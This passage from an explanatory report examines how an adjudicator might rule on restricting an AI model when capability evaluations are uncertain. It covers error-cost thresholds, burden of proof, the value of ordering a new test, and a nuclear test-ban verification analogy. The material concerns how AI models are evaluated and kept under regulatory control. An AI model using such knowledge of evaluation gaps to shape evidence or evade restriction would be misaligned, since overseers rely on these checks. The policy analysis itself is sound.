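| Costs of the two mistakes | Restrict if the chance is above | At 38% | At 44% |
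|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongly restricting is 9 times as bad | 90% | Clear | Clear |
| Equally bad | 50% | Clear | Clear |
| Wrongly clearing is 4 times as bad | 20% | Restrict | Restrict |

The ruling depends far more on how bad each kind of error would be than on the choice between 38% and 44%. Those two figures lead to different rulings only if wrongly clearing the model is between about 1.3 and 1.6 times as bad as wrongly restricting it.

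*Burden of Proof*, a Yale Law Journal article, compares this with medicine, where doctors weigh a treatment's benefit to people who have the disease against its harm to those who don't. In engineering, guidance from the standards bodies ISO/IEC (2012) similarly allows testers to set acceptance limits that balance the risk of passing a faulty item against the risk of rejecting a sound one. Most legal scholars, however, don't accept that courts should reason this way, and one of their worries is that a probability can seem credible even when much of the evidence is missing.

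The burden of proof determines who loses when the evidence falls short. Suppose the law requires 75% confidence. If the regulator has to prove that the model is above the threshold, 38% is too little and the developer wins. If the developer has to prove that the model is below it, 62% is also too little and the regulator wins. The side with the burden of proof loses at any probability between 25% and 75%. That range includes 34%, 38%, 44% and the 73% from the corrected outside test, so the burden of proof decides this case at any of those probabilities.

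An adjudicator may also have choices besides restricting or clearing the model. *The Illusion of Evaluation* (2026), which concerns AI products, includes "indeterminate" among the verdicts a reviewer can reach on a claim. It also notes that a result can be good enough for choosing between two configurations of a system but not for deploying either. In the invented case, the adjudicator could keep the model on limited release.

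### When to order a new test

A ruling on the 38% figure has a good chance of being wrong, and health economists have a way to decide whether to wait for better evidence. *How to Ease the Pain of Taking a Diagnostic Point of Care* explains that the expected cost of uncertainty combines the chance of a wrong decision with its consequences. That cost is the most anyone should pay for perfect information.

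Suppose wrongly restricting the model would cost $100 million and wrongly clearing it would cost $400 million. With a 38% chance that clearing is wrong, clearing has an expected cost of $152 million and restricting has an expected cost of $62 million. The adjudicator should therefore restrict the model, and even a perfect test would be worth no more than $62 million.

An imperfect test with no expected bias and a standard error of 3 points would need about 280 tasks. There is about a 41% chance that its result would lead the adjudicator to clear the model instead. Averaged over its possible results, the test would cut the expected cost from $62 million to about $35 million. Ordering it makes sense if the test and the delay together cost less than $27 million. The cost of the delay depends on the model's release status, since an openly released model could do harm during testing and a restricted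 one loses sales.

The new test also has to reduce the uncertainty of the combined estimate. If the developer ran 2,400 tasks instead of 600, its own standard error would halve, but the combined standard error would stay at 4.1 points, because nearly all the doubt about the developer's result comes from bias. If the outside tester ran 400 tasks instead of 100, with time to do them properly, the combined standard error would fall to 2.4 points.

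A regulator can often begin with a lighter test. *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (2026) suggests starting with a cyber test that gives the model a lot of guidance, and ordering heavier ones only if there are signs of higher risk. A model that fails with so much help is probably not very capable, but success is only weak evidence of danger. The light test would be of little use here, because all three suppliers have already found that the model can do a good share of the tasks.

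If the developer caused the gap in the evidence, for example by giving the outside tester four days instead of 20, the restrictions should stay in place until the new result arrives. Otherwise developers would gain by keeping files inconclusive.

In the nuclear dispute, combining several seismic methods would have reduced random error but not the bias caused by the rock. The Office of Technology Assessment recommended calibrating the test sites with explosions of known size. In 1988 the two governments held joint experiments at each other's sites, where the Americans used their preferred method, a cable beside the bomb that the shock wave crushes. Van der Vink and Paine relate that this method measured the American explosion at roughly 155 to 163 kilotons, over the treaty limit, while the Soviet news agency reported a seismic estimate of 140. The American government said the test had complied.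 The treaty's negotiators had foreseen such problems and allowed each country one or two slight, unintended breaches a year. An adjudicator who orders a new test should likewise decide beforehand how to treat a borderline score, such as 51%.
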